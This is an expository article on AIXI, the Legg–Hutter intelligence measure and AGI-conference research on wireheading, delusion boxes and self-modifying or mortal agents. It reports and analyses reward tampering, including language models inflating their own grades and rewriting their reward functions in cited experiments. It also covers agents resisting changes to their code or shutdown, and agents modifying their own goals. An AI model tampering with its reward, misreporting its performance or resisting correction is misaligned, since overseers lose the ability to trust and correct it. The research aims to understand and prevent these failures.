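# AIXI and Universal AI Research at the AGI Conferences

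## AIXI, the measure of intelligence built on it, and the AGI conferences

AIXI is a mathematical model of an ideal learning agent. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced it in 2000 and developed it in detail in a 2005 book. The agent starts with no knowledge of its surroundings. It considers every world that a computer program could simulate, gives more weight to simpler worlds, and chooses the actions that promise the most reward on average across all of them. No computer can run AIXI exactly, but it is useful because it is precise enough for researchers to prove theorems about it. The wider theory of agents that perform well in all computable environments is called Universal AI.

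Since 2008, researchers have brought some of the theory's stranger questions to a series of conferences on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning machines with broad ability rather than skill at one task. They have asked whether such an agent would tamper with its own reward, rewrite its goals, or protect itself from destruction. The answers depend on details of the model, so the model is described first.

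### How AIXI chooses an action

In each cycle of interaction, AIXI sends an action to its environment, which returns an observation and a reward. *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Hutter, 2012) gives a limb movement as an example of an action and a camera image as an example of an observation. The reward is a number, and nonzero rewards can be rare. In chess, for example, the reward can be +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 at every other moment. The history is everything exchanged so far, and a policy is a rule that gives the next action for every possible history.

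Because the reward comes from the environment, the goal does too. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) illustrates this with a game in which a player guesses how many heads two tossed coins will show and keeps the coins after a correct guess. If the coins are fair, the best policy is always to guess one head. If they are strongly biased, a player who keeps count will eventually notice and change the guess. The player is not told which kind of coins they are, and AIXI has the same difficulty on a far larger scale, since it does not know which environment it is in.

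AIXI's starting beliefs are the universal prior, which goes back to Ray Solomonoff's work on prediction in the 1960s. The hypotheses are computer programs that take the agent's actions as input and produce observations and rewards. Each program has a weight that halves with every extra bit of its length, which formalizes Occam's razor, the preference for simple explanations. Legg and Hutter illustrate this preference with the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8. Almost anyone would say the next number is 10, following the formula 2k, but 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 fits the first four numbers equally well and gives 58 as the fifth.

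Environments that involve chance need no separate treatment, because a mixture of deterministic programs can reproduce them. Some programs stop producing output, so the probabilities of the next observation may sum to less than one. Such a probability assignment is called a semimeasure. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, regard it as mainly a technical device, but mention that the missing probability can be read as a chance that the agent dies.

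Hutter writes the rule for choosing an action in one line:

$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{o_k r_k}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{o_m r_m}\,[r_k+\cdots+r_m]\sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_1\ldots a_m)\,=\,o_1r_1\ldots o_mr_m}2^{-\ell(q)}$$

The formula is easiest to read from the right. The letter q stands for a program, ℓ(q) for its length in bits, and U for a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program. The condition under the last sum admits only programs that, given the actions a₁ to aₘ, print exactly the observations and rewards o₁r₁ to oₘrₘ. That sequence includes the actual past, so any program that contradicts the history drops out of the sum. AIXI learns only through this elimination. The square bracket holds the total reward from the present cycle k to the last cycle of the agent's life, m. Each remaining sum averages over what the environment might return. Each "max" stands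 for a later choice, which the agent will make using what it has learned by then. The "arg max" picks the action with the highest resulting value.

As a simplified example, suppose that only the next reward counts and that two programs fit the history, one 10 bits long and the other 13. (The real sum always includes infinitely many programs.) Their weights are 2⁻¹⁰ and 2⁻¹³, a ratio of eight to one, so their probabilities are 8/9 and 1/9.

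| | Reward under the 10-bit program (8/9) | Reward under the 13-bit program (1/9) | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.444 |
| Action 2 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.467 |

AIXI takes action 2, although the likelier program favours action 1. It gives up a probable gain of 0.1 for an improbable gain of 1, which is the better choice as long as the shorter program is less than ten times as probable as the longer one. If the longer program had 14 bits, the ratio would be sixteen to one, and AIXI would take action 1, which would have a value of 0.471 against 0.435 for action 2. A single bit can therefore reverse a decision, and the number of bits a program needs depends on the language it is written in. This dependence is the weakest point in the theory.

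### From the agent to a measure of intelligence

Legg and Hutter used the same ingredients to build a score. They had gone through some 70 informal definitions of intelligence and drew from them the "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Their formal version is:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) := \sum_{\mu\in E}2^{-K(\mu)}\,V_\mu^\pi$$

Here π is the agent's policy and μ is an environment. E is the set of all computable environments whose total reward never exceeds 1, and V is the policy's expected total reward in μ. K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of μ, the length of the shortest program that describes it. The weights have to decrease because a plain average over infinitely many environments is impossible, and halving them with each additional bit of complexity follows the universal prior.

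The resulting ranking is sensible at the low end. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, scores very low because it can only play chess, which is one fairly complex environment among infinitely many. A simple learner scores higher if it keeps a table of which action has brought the most reward after each observation and acts at random a tenth of the time.

AIXI scores highest on this measure. A policy's score is the weighted sum of its rewards across all environments, which equals its expected reward in a single environment that mixes them all in proportion to their weights. AIXI is defined as the policy with the highest expected reward in that mixture. The proof is therefore sound but nearly circular, so the top score is not independent evidence of AIXI's intelligence. In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report whose authors include Hutter and Legg, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026)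 treat AIXI as the upper bound on machine intelligence in this sense, but add that it does not earn the highest reward in every environment.

Legg and Hutter illustrate that last point with a game. A questioner lays out twenty ten-dollar notes and gives the player one each time the player answers "Yes". After twelve rounds, any intelligent player will keep saying "Yes". In the thirteenth round, the questioner shoots any player who says it. A player not intelligent enough to spot the pattern might survive by luck, and Legg and Hutter do not want a measure of intelligence to count that in the player's favour.

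The weights can be criticized for favoring simple environments too heavily. Almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, as *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) points out, but performance on the rest determines nearly the whole score. An agent could therefore do badly in every complex environment and lose almost none of its score. The measure is also impractical, because no program can compute K. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and Veness (2011) conceded that the definition is unsuitable for testing real agents directly and proposed an approximation.

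### What is left of AIXI's optimality

AIXI is incomputable for the same kind of reason. It therefore cannot appear among its own hypotheses, and the model places the agent outside the world it acts on. Leike and Hutter proved that computable policies can come arbitrarily close to AIXI's score. A lookup table of AIXI's actions for the first k steps is enough if k is so large that later rewards hardly count, but there is no algorithm for finding this table. Practical approximations exist, and Hutter reports that one learned tic-tac-toe, Pac-Man and a simplified form of poker by trial and error, without being given the rules. But Genewein and colleagues note that brute-force versions need very rapidly increasing computation to improve steadily.

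AIXI also has a limitation that more computing power would not remove. Hutter had conjectured that AIXI would, in the long run and on average, do as well in any computable environment as an agent that knew the environment from the start. Orseau (2010), in *Optimality Issues of Universal Greedy Agents with Static Priors*, disproved this and extended the result to agents with an infinite horizon and to any fixed prior. AIXI falls short because it explores too little. It tries an unfamiliar action only when the information seems worth the reward it forgoes. Once it has a decent routine and thinks an alternative unlikely enough to be better, it stops trying the alternative, so it may never correct a mistaken belief about it. AIXI does learn to predict the consequences of the actions it keeps taking.

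The universal prior depends on the choice of Turing machine, because a program that is short on one machine may be long on another. The choice hardly matters for pure prediction, since changing machines alters the number of errors only by a constant. Leike and Hutter showed that it matters much more for an agent, because an agent sees only the results of the actions it took, while a predictor sees the next symbol whatever it guessed.

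Leike and Hutter construct a "dogmatic prior" for any computable policy, however foolish. They define an environment that behaves exactly like the ordinary blend of all environments as long as the agent follows the policy, but gives zero reward forever after the first departure, an outcome they call hell. They then choose a machine on which this environment has a very short program. While the agent obeys, the hell environment and the ordinary blend predict the same observations, so no observation can lower the probability of hell.

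If ε, the parameter that sets how dogmatic the prior is, equals 0.01, the hell environment has a probability of 1/(1 + ε), about 99 per cent, and keeps that probability. Rewards range from 0 to 1, so departing from the policy has an expected value of at most 0.0099. AIXI will therefore stick to the policy as long as the policy's expected value is above 0.01. In a task that rewards each correctly predicted bit, a dogmatic prior can keep AIXI on a policy that predicts every third bit correctly, even though tossing a coin would get about half of them right.

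The measure of intelligence has the same weakness as the agent. AIXI with a dogmatic prior can score close to the minimum on a version of the measure based on a different machine. With the right choice of machine, any computable policy can score very close to the maximum, even the policy of doing nothing. Leike and Hutter also showed that every policy is Pareto optimal in the class of all computable environments, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in all of them and better in some. AIXI's Pareto optimality therefore doesn't distinguish it from other policies. They concluded that AIXI is a theory of intelligence relative to a choice of machine.

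Leike and Hutter acknowledge that their machines are unnatural, but there is no accepted account of what a natural machine would be, and the obvious test does not exclude theirs. That test is whether two machines can imitate each other using few extra bits. With ε at 0.01, the dogmatic machine can run the ordinary machine's programs with at most 7 extra bits. Legg and Hutter had been reassured by the idea that such translation overheads are small for reasonable machines. They were right about measuring complexity, but when the agent has to choose actions, 7 bits are enough to ruin it.

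The result does not affect an agent that cares only about the next reward, because the threat of hell lies in the future. It also does not affect agents in a class of environments where every state remains reachable and no mistake is permanent, provided that they look further and further ahead as they age. In other environments, the remedy is to make the agent explore more than its own calculation would justify. Tor Lattimore's agent BayesExp (2013) does this and attains the long-run average guarantee that AIXI lacks, whatever the choice of machine, but it takes actions that it knows are very likely to lose reward or be dangerous. The guarantee is also weaker than it sounds, since an agent can meet it by falling into a trap where every option is equally bad and then behaving optimally there.

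*A Model-Free Universal AI* (Kim and Lee, 2026) introduces an agent called AIQI, which keeps no model of its environment. It predicts the future reward that will follow each action and takes the action with the best prediction, but occasionally acts at random. Kim and Lee proved that AIQI eventually comes within any chosen margin of the best possible performance if its hypotheses include the true pattern of rewards under its own behaviour. It is the first agent without an environment model to have such a guarantee across general environments.

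### The conferences, the journal and the argument over resources

The AGI conferences have taken place every year since 2008. The nonprofit AGI Society (2026) hosts them and publishes the Journal of Artificial General Intelligence (JAGI). Hutter has sat on the steering committee and co-edited the 2009 proceedings with Ben Goertzel and Pascal Hitzler, and the 2010 proceedings with Eric Baum and Emanuel Kitzelmann. Universal AI has always been one of many approaches at the conferences, alongside cognitive architectures, logic-based systems and theories of consciousness. The 2025 conference in Reykjavik still included work on it, such as *Quantum AIXI* by Elija Perrier and *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* by Cole Wyeth and Hutter, both listed in the computer-science bibliography dblp (*18th AGI 2025*). The nineteenth conference took place in San Francisco in July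 2026, and the second volume of its proceedings appeared in October. According to the description at Late Knight Books (*Artificial General Intelligence*, 2026), there were 60 full papers from 167 submissions, with a common theme of embodiment and "epistemic foundations". The description does not mention AIXI.

The best-known rival to Legg and Hutter's definition appeared in JAGI. In *On Defining Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Pei Wang argued that intelligence is a system's ability to adapt to its surroundings with "insufficient knowledge and resources", the principle behind his reasoning system NARS. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) quotes this definition and presents Wang as following Legg and Hutter, since both make adaptation central. This comparison fits the adaptation part of Wang's definition but not the limit on resources. AIXI starts with insufficient knowledge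 but has no shortage of resources. It remembers its entire history perfectly and, before every action, searches through every course its remaining life could take. AIXI therefore does not count as intelligent under Wang's definition, even though it has the highest possible Legg–Hutter score.

Wang disagrees with Legg and Hutter over whether resource limits are part of intelligence or only an obstacle to it. A system with little time and memory has to decide what to ignore, what to forget and when to stop thinking. AIXI never has to make those decisions, so theorems about its choices can't show how to make them well, and they may be most of what intelligence consists of in practice. Legg and Hutter define intelligence by what an agent achieves and deliberately put no conditions on its internal workings, which lets them compare a human, a chess computer and an incomputable ideal on one scale.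 Wang's definition gives up that scale but includes the limits that every real system faces. His definition is more useful for building a system, though resource limits are a distraction when the goal is to find an upper bound.

Two AGI-25 papers returned the dispute to the measure. *Resource-Relativized Legg-Hutter Intelligence*, by Kyle Fuller, Deacon Sawyer, James Oswald and Thomas Ferguson, which dblp lists in the first volume, makes the score relative to resources, the element Wang found missing. Any finite budget changes which agents rank highest, because AIXI cannot run within one and the lookup table that comes close to its score has to fit into memory. The best agent for a small budget may therefore be quite unlike the best agent for a large one.

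Oswald and Ferguson, with Selmer Bringsjord, also wrote *On the Arrowian Impossibility of Machine Intelligence Measures*. Kenneth Arrow's theorem, from voting theory, concerns rules that merge several people's rankings into one. With three or more options, no rule can meet all three of these conditions: respecting unanimous preferences, ordering any two options solely by how the voters rank those two, and not letting one voter decide everything. In the analogy with intelligence, environments take the place of voters, and an agent's rank in each environment depends on the reward it earns there.

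Legg–Hutter intelligence satisfies unanimity and has no dictator, so on Arrow's terms it must fail the middle condition. The worked choice above shows how, if the two actions stand for two agents and the two programs for two environments. Agent 2 wins by 0.467 to 0.444. If agent 1's reward in the first environment rises from 0.5 to 0.6, both environments still rank the agents as before, but agent 1 now wins by 0.533 to 0.467. The sum depends on the size of the gaps as well as their order. A defender of the measure can reply that it should, since a large success ought to count for more than a narrow one. But this works only if half a point of reward in one environment is the same amount of success as half a point in another, which Legg and Hutter simply stipulate by capping the total reward in every environment at 1.

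## Agents that can change what they observe

AIXI receives its reward as part of an observation and treats it as accurate. In a real machine, the reward signal would pass through sensors, wires and memory, which are all parts of the world the machine can act on. A capable machine might find it easier to alter the signal than to earn the reward. Researchers call this wireheading. The name goes back to a 1954 experiment by James Olds and Peter Milner, in which a rat could press a bar to send current through a wire into the reward centre of its brain. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2013) recounts the experiment.

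### The delusion box and four agents

*Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011), presented at AGI-11, gives the problem a mathematical form. It splits the environment into an inner environment, which contains the agent's task, and a delusion box, which sits between the inner environment and the agent. The delusion box can rewrite observations before they reach the agent.

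Each action has two components: an ordinary action, which goes to the inner environment, and a program, which goes to the box. The inner environment returns an observation, the box runs the program on it, and the agent receives the result:

$$o_t = d_t(o^e_t)$$

Here oᵉₜ is the observation that the inner environment produced at step t, dₜ is the agent's program, and oₜ is what the agent observes. At first, the program passes every observation through unchanged. Later the agent can change the program to make itself observe whatever it chooses. The inner environment cannot read the program. Real tampering usually takes effort and may alert somebody, so the box is an extreme case. Ring and Orseau chose it for simplicity and to stress how much control an agent has over its immediate surroundings.

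The agent does not know in advance that a box exists. Ring and Orseau ask what it would do after finding one, so they assume that it has explored enough to become as confident of the box's existence as their argument requires. This is a substantial assumption because Orseau had earlier shown that AIXI explores too little, and an agent with a satisfactory routine might never find the box.

The four agents being compared all plan as AIXI does, but they replace the reward with a utility function, a rule that scores histories. A horizon function sets how much each future step counts.

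| Agent | Utility | Steps that count | Uses the box? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward-seeking | The latest reward, between 0 and 1 | The next m steps, equally | Yes |
| Goal-seeking | 1 at the step when the observations show the goal achieved, otherwise 0 | All, each half as much as the one before | Yes |
| Prediction-seeking | 1 for a correct prediction of the latest observation, otherwise 0 | The next m steps, equally | Yes |
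| Knowledge-seeking | Minus the prior probability of the history | Only the step m cycles ahead | No |

AIXI is the reward-seeking agent with the universal prior.

### Which agents use the box

The reward-seeking agent can program the box to replace every reward with 1. Let P be its probability that the box exists, and r the average reward that it expects without using the box. If it tries the box, it gets 1 per step if the box exists and at worst 0 if not, so trying is worth at least P. If it leaves the box alone, it gets r if the box exists and at best 1 if not, so abstaining is worth at most Pr + (1 − P). Trying is therefore certain to be better once

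$$P > Pr + (1-P), \quad\text{that is,}\quad P > \frac{1}{2-r}.$$

The threshold is 0.50 for an agent that is failing at its task (r = 0), 0.67 for r = 0.5, and 0.91 for r = 0.9. It rises because a more successful agent has less to gain from the box. These values are upper bounds, since the derivation assumes the worst about trying the box and the best about abstaining. If a failed attempt loses the agent nothing, it gains by trying at any probability above zero.

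For the goal-seeking agent, each step of delay halves the value of success. Suppose three faked observations would show the goal as achieved, while the real work takes ten steps. Faking is then worth at least P × 2⁻³ and working is worth 2⁻¹⁰, so the agent fakes whenever P exceeds 2⁻⁷, which is less than 1 per cent. It needs far less confidence than the reward-seeking agent because the box saves it seven steps.

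The prediction-seeking agent does best in an environment it can predict perfectly. A universal predictor makes roughly as many errors as there are bits in the shortest description of its environment, so it makes many errors in learning a complex world. It makes fewer in learning only that the world contains a box, because the class of environments with a box has more prior weight than any single environment in that class. Once the agent believes the box exists, it can program the box to show it only zeros and predict every later observation correctly.

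When it uses the box, the reward-seeking agent has to replace only the reward and can keep seeing everything else. Ring and Orseau compare it to a drug user who can still reason. The goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents have to replace their observations, so they can no longer see the world.

The knowledge-seeking agent gains when an observation rules out environments that it had considered possible. A run of zeros that it programmed itself rules out none of the possible inner environments, since every world with a box would produce the same zeros. Real observations rule out some of those worlds, so the agent has a reason to leave the box alone. In *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence* (Muehlhauser, 2013), Orseau said that knowledge, unlike reward, "cannot be faked", because the agent already knows whatever it would itself put into the world.

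Ring and Orseau support most of their results with informal "arguments" rather than proofs, and call them "statements" rather than theorems. The reward-seeking agent's bound is simple enough that the lack of a formal proof hardly matters. The case for the knowledge-seeking agent is weaker, because they argue it only for a version that already knows its environment and expect the learning version to behave similarly. They also claim only that this agent will not consistently use the box. Orseau (2011) later proved an optimality result for a learning agent of this kind, for a class of horizon functions, in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents*.

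That agent still worked only in deterministic environments. An agent that prefers improbable histories scores well by watching coin tosses, because any particular sequence of 20 fair tosses has a probability of about one in a million. But if the agent already knows that the coin is fair, it learns nothing from the tosses. Orseau acknowledged in the interview that the agent might stare at a detuned television forever, and that one could consider this a kind of self-delusion.

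Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013), in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments*, fixed the fault by scoring each observation by how much it changes the agent's beliefs about its environment. Another toss of a coin known to be fair changes no beliefs, so it scores zero. They showed that the new agent does not treat noise as information, avoids inescapable traps, and learns to predict the consequences even of actions it does not take, which AIXI is not guaranteed to do.

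Ring and Orseau concluded that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best basis for an AGI. Such an agent resists the delusion box because it has no task whose completion it could fake. But this also means that nobody can ask it to cure a disease or to leave something alone, and it may learn as much from a destructive experiment as from a harmless one. Other researchers proposed remedies that try to let people still give an agent a goal.

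### Three remedies

In *Learning What to Value*, also presented at AGI-11, Dewey (2011) argued that an agent built to maximise reward will often pursue goals that conflict with people's. Dewey's alternative, the value learner, starts with many candidate utility functions and treats its experience as evidence about which one is right. It then maximises expected utility under that uncertainty. The designers must specify what counts as evidence for the goal, but they do not have to write down the goal itself.

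An agent that learns its goal from evidence may have a reason to manufacture the evidence. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection*, established conditions under which agents manipulate their own value learning in this way. Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, give a small example with a chess player that learns its utility function from rewards. It can steer the game to a neutral position or to a loss, and it considers two utility functions:

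| | Probability | Neutral position | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| u₁ (the true one) | 2/3 | 0 | −1 |
| u₂ | 1/3 | 0 | +1 |

Under its current beliefs, the agent values a loss at −1/3, so it should avoid losing. But if it loses on purpose and sets its reward sensor to always read +1, it will become certain of u₂, because a reward of +1 after a loss is possible only under u₂. Under u₂, the loss is worth 1. An agent that judges outcomes by the beliefs it will hold afterwards therefore prefers to lose. Everitt and Hutter proved that, without further constraints, such an agent gives every action the same value as an ordinary reward maximiser does.

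Their result concerns learning from a reward signal, but Dewey's scheme also allows other rules of evidence. A rule that ignored fabricated evidence would solve the problem. However, the designers would need a way to tell fabricated evidence from genuine evidence, which is most of the original difficulty.

Hibbard's *Model-Based Utility Functions* (JAGI, 2012) changed what the utility function measures. The agent infers a model of the world from its history and computes utility from the state of that model. An agent tasked with keeping a room warm could raise the thermometer reading by holding a match under it, but the agent's history would include the match, so its estimate of the room's temperature would hardly change.

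In *Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors* (AGI-12), Hibbard explained why this is compatible with Ring and Orseau's result. Their self-deluding agents score only observations, while a model-based utility function also depends on the agent's actions, so it can reflect whether the agent has blinded itself. An agent with such a function also has a reason to keep observing, because knowing more about the state of the world helps it choose better actions. Hibbard noted that this reason disappears in a deterministic world once the agent has learned how the world works, since it can then calculate the state without observing it.

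The approach depends on an accurate model. Hibbard agrees but replies that an agent with a bad model has simpler problems than wireheading, just as someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may die trying to dry their hair. The designers must also find the right quantity inside the model, which is harder. Everitt and Hutter point out that this may be very difficult if the model is as opaque as a neural network, or if the goal is as vague as making humans happy. Defining utility over the state of the world does not by itself remove the incentive to tamper, because the sensor is part of that state and the utility function could still score its reading.

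Hibbard found another danger in his own proposal for a utility function based on human values. If the agent scores a future by how satisfied its model of each person would be with it, the agent can raise the score by changing the people. He proposed using the values people held when the agent began to act, and counting only the people alive at that time, so that the agent gains nothing by creating easily satisfied humans. This removes the incentive, but it ties the agent to the values of that moment unless somebody decides when it may update them.

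Everitt and Hutter, at AGI-16, kept the reward as evidence about the utility function but restricted the agent's actions. Their agent has two sets of beliefs. One, B, predicts the reward that the sensor will report in each state of the world. The other, C, gives each candidate utility function a probability, and so implies how likely each state is to deserve each reward. When the sensor works, B and C agree. After the chess player has lost and fixed its sensor at +1, B gives a reward of +1 a probability of 1, while C gives it only 1/3. The agent may take an action a only if the two agree on every reward r in every state s that the action might lead to:

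$$B(s\mid a)>0 \;\Rightarrow\; B(r\mid s)=C(r\mid s)$$

With this restriction, the formula for an action's value becomes simpler:

$$V(a)=\sum_{s}B(s\mid a)\Big[\sum_{u}u(s)\,C(u)\Big]$$

The formula no longer includes the reward. The agent weights the utility functions u by its current beliefs, so it gains nothing by planning to change those beliefs. The chess player therefore compares −1/3 for the loss with 0 for the neutral position and does not lose on purpose. The agent can still learn from what it observes, which Everitt and Hutter compare to looking for milk in a fridge. Deciding to look should not change anyone's belief that there is milk, but seeing the milk should. They adapted this principle from Armstrong. It is appealing in practice because the agent can apply the test by querying its own beliefs, so the designers don't need to list forbidden ways to tamper.

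Everitt and Hutter also ran a toy test with 20 states, each combining one of five situations with one of four sensor settings. The reward maximiser always chose the setting that reported the top reward of 3. Under most parameter settings, the restricted agent was permitted only actions that left the sensor intact.

The proof assumes that B and C agree whenever the sensor is intact and that at least one action passes the test. To show that the agent also learns the right utility function, Everitt and Hutter assume that sensors go wrong only when the agent deliberately interferes with them. The candidate utility functions must also not favour a doctored sensor. Some tampering still passes the test. In the neutral position, where both utility functions give 0, a sensor stuck at 0 looks correct, so the agent is allowed to break the sensor this way, though it has no incentive to.

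Two of the restrictions matter especially for an agent like AIXI. The theorem covers a single action followed by a single reward, whereas wireheading is most worrying in an agent that plans over a long life. The test also excludes any action with even a tiny chance of leading to a state where B and C disagree. An agent that assigns some probability to every computable world will find such a chance in almost every action, so it might have no permitted actions left. Everitt and Hutter list the extension to many steps and a looser version of the test as open problems.

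### An experiment with language models

Africa and Ting (2025), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, built something close to a delusion box for trained models. They first proved a lemma that matches Ring and Orseau's argument for an agent that is certain the box exists. If tampering always earns a reward of 1 and honest work earns at most r < 1, tampering earns at least 1 − r more.

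They then trained two language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, by reinforcement learning on three tasks: judging whether a film review is positive, single-digit arithmetic, and summarising a news article in one sentence. Each run lasted 500 rounds. In the Control condition, the reward was an external score of the answer. In the Honest condition, the model also graded its own answer, but the grade did not affect the reward. In the Selfgrade condition, the model's grade was the reward. Honest and Selfgrade used the same prompts, so any difference between them comes from whether the grade determined the reward.

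On summarisation, Llama's reward in the Selfgrade condition rose to about 0.95, while its accuracy, measured by overlap with a reference summary, was about 0.05. In the Control condition, both were about 0.20. Africa and Ting measured grade inflation as the average grade minus the average accuracy. Inflation was about 0.92 in the Selfgrade condition and 0.55 in the Honest condition, so more than half of the Selfgrade inflation was overconfidence that the models showed without any incentive, and the link to reward accounts for the remaining 0.37. For film reviews, inflation in the Selfgrade condition was only about 0.20.

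The incentive is the one that Ring and Orseau described. The model controlled the signal it was trained to maximise, the signal rose to near its maximum, and performance on the task collapsed. The difference between tasks also fits the 1 − r rule, since honest summaries earned little reward and so left the most to gain from tampering. Mistral fits the pattern less well, because it inflated its grades in arithmetic but kept an accuracy of 0.75. It may have done so because it could already add and the training did little to remove the skill. This is likelier than Africa and Ting's suggestion that a capable model may treat the task and the tampering as two sources of reward, since correct answers earned nothing in that condition.

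In the 2011 argument, Ring and Orseau's agent infers that a box exists, works out what it could gain, and decides to use it, whereas Africa and Ting made the box a required part of every answer. Their training method reinforces whatever earned more reward, so it would push grades up even in a model with no representation of where its reward came from. The result confirms that the incentive shapes behaviour, but it is not evidence that a model will look for a way to control its reward. Both models were also small, and giving oneself a high grade is about the simplest form of tampering.

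There is some evidence that language models can learn to tamper with their own reward without being trained to do so. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reviews a 2024 experiment in which Carson Denison and colleagues trained language models on a series of tasks that were increasingly easy to game. Some of the models went on to rewrite their own reward function. They did so in fewer than 1 per cent of trials, after a training sequence designed to encourage gaming, but further training against gaming did not eliminate the behaviour.

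## Agents that can change themselves or be destroyed

AIXI cannot rewrite its own reward function or any other part of itself, because its program lies outside the world it acts on, where nothing can edit or delete it. Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring dropped this assumption in two AGI-11 papers that won the 2011 Solomonoff AGI Theory Prize.

### Mortality and the survival agent

In *Self-Modification and Mortality in Artificial Agents*, Orseau and Ring let agents rewrite their own code. One of their thought experiments, described in the Alignment Forum's entry *Simpleton Gambit*, involves an action that brings the agent more reward than any other but leaves it unable to choose further actions. A utility maximiser takes that action. If it has misread the situation and the reward never comes, it has lost its ability to choose and gained nothing. An agent becomes mortal, in Orseau and Ring's sense,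 once its code can change so that it no longer pursues its utility function.

In the companion paper, which introduced the delusion box, Ring and Orseau also let the environment rewrite the agent. The agent's code is stored in the inner environment, and an imaginary, infinitely fast computer outside the world runs it. At each step, the agent outputs an ordinary action, a program for the delusion box and the code it intends to run next. The environment returns an observation and the code that will run, which may differ from what the agent chose.

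Ring and Orseau then define a survival agent, whose utility is 1 at every step where its code is still the original and 0 otherwise. It explores only when doing so helps it avoid danger. Suppose one action deletes the agent's code for one step before the environment restores it. Once the agent assigns this a high enough probability, it never tries the action again, so it won't find out if the action later becomes harmless.

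In a special case, a reward-seeking agent with a delusion box behaves exactly like the survival agent. The agent's code can be only the original or a "simpleton", a program that always takes the same action, which sets the box to report a reward of 0 and keeps the simpleton in place. The original agent sets the box to report a reward of 1, so it receives 1 at every step while its code is intact and 0 afterwards, which is the survival agent's utility function. If both agents look 100 steps ahead and an accident after 40 steps would turn them into simpletons, both value that future at 40 and a future without the accident at 100. The reward-seeking agent can still watch the world for threats to its code, but it has no other interest in the world.

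Ring and Orseau argue this for an agent that already knows its environment and expect a learning agent to end up the same way. The equivalence also depends on what the simpleton does after it replaces the agent's code. If it kept the box at 1, the replacement would harm only the survival agent, which values nothing but keeping its code intact. The reward-seeking agent protects its code only to protect its reward, but that is enough reason for it to resist anyone who wants to turn off the box.

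Using the box blinds the goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents to danger, so it conflicts with their survival. A goal-seeking agent might first make itself safe by hiding, removing threats or negotiating, and then use the box. The knowledge-seeking agent also has to stay intact to keep learning, but survival is only a means for it, since it gains nothing unless it observes something new. The risk of death still makes it more timid.

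### Which goal judges the future, and which policy acts in it

Stephen Omohundro argued at AGI-08 that any sufficiently intelligent system will protect its goals, because a goal is more likely to be achieved if the system's future versions share it. At AGI-16, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) turned this argument into theorems in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*. They found that it holds only for agents that calculate value in a particular way.

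In their model, each action combines something the agent does in the world with a choice of the policy or utility function it will have at the next step. The agent can modify itself in any way at any time. This exaggerates what a real machine could do, but a guarantee for such an agent also covers less capable ones. The utility functions score only what happens in the world and contain no penalty for self-modification. Everitt and colleagues judge the agent's performance by its original utility function, which they assume captures what the designers want.

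The three kinds of agent differ in how they answer two questions about the future.

| Agent | Whose utility function judges the future? | Whose policy acts in it? |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The future agent's | The current agent's, though the result holds either way |
| Ignorant | The current agent's | The current agent's |
| Realistic | The current agent's | The future agent's |

In symbols, the value of an action at step t is

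$$Q^{\text{he}}=\mathbb{E}_{\text{ig}}\sum_{k\ge t}\gamma^{k-t}u_{k+1}(h_k),\qquad Q^{\text{ig}}=\mathbb{E}_{\text{ig}}\sum_{k\ge t}\gamma^{k-t}u_t(h_k),\qquad Q^{\text{re}}=\mathbb{E}_{\text{re}}\sum_{k\ge t}\gamma^{k-t}u_t(h_k).$$

Here hₖ is the history of the world up to step k, uₜ is the agent's utility function at step t, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that makes later steps count for less. The expectation marked "ig" assumes the current policy will choose all future actions, while the one marked "re" accounts for changes of policy.

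Everitt and colleagues describe an agent that plays chess by typing its moves into a text interface. A bug lets it type a command that replaces its utility function with one that always returns 1. Suppose γ is 0.9 and honest play earns 0.6 per step under the original utility function. After the modification, every move seems perfect to the agent, so it plays carelessly and earns only 0.1 per step under the original function.

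| Agent | Value of honest play | Value of setting utility to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 0.6/(1 − 0.9) = 6 | 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 |
| Ignorant | 6 | 6 |
| Realistic | 6 | 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.1/(1 − 0.9) = 1.5 |

The hedonistic agent modifies itself. The realistic agent does not, because it foresees that it would play carelessly afterwards and judges that play by its current goal. Its figure is 1.5 rather than 1 because the change takes effect only after the current move. The ignorant agent sees no difference between modifying itself and not, since it expects to keep playing as before. If it happens to enter the command to modify itself, it will actually get 1.5.

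The theorems generalise these three outcomes. Theorem 14 states that a hedonistic agent can do no better than to set its utility to 1 at every step. Utility never exceeds 1, so no policy can be worth more than 1/(1 − γ), and this policy reaches that value. Everitt and colleagues fear that the agent might then care only about surviving to enjoy its utility, but they allow that it might not mind being shut down. The answer depends largely on whether the new utility function also assigns 1 to a future in which the agent is off.

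According to Theorem 15, an ignorant agent is indifferent between any two self-modifications that accompany the same action in the world. It expects its current policy to continue in both cases, so it predicts the same future and gives it the same score. The danger is therefore accidental self-modification, such as damage to its own circuits. AIXI is an ignorant agent because its formula leaves out the possibility that an action could change how it chooses later.

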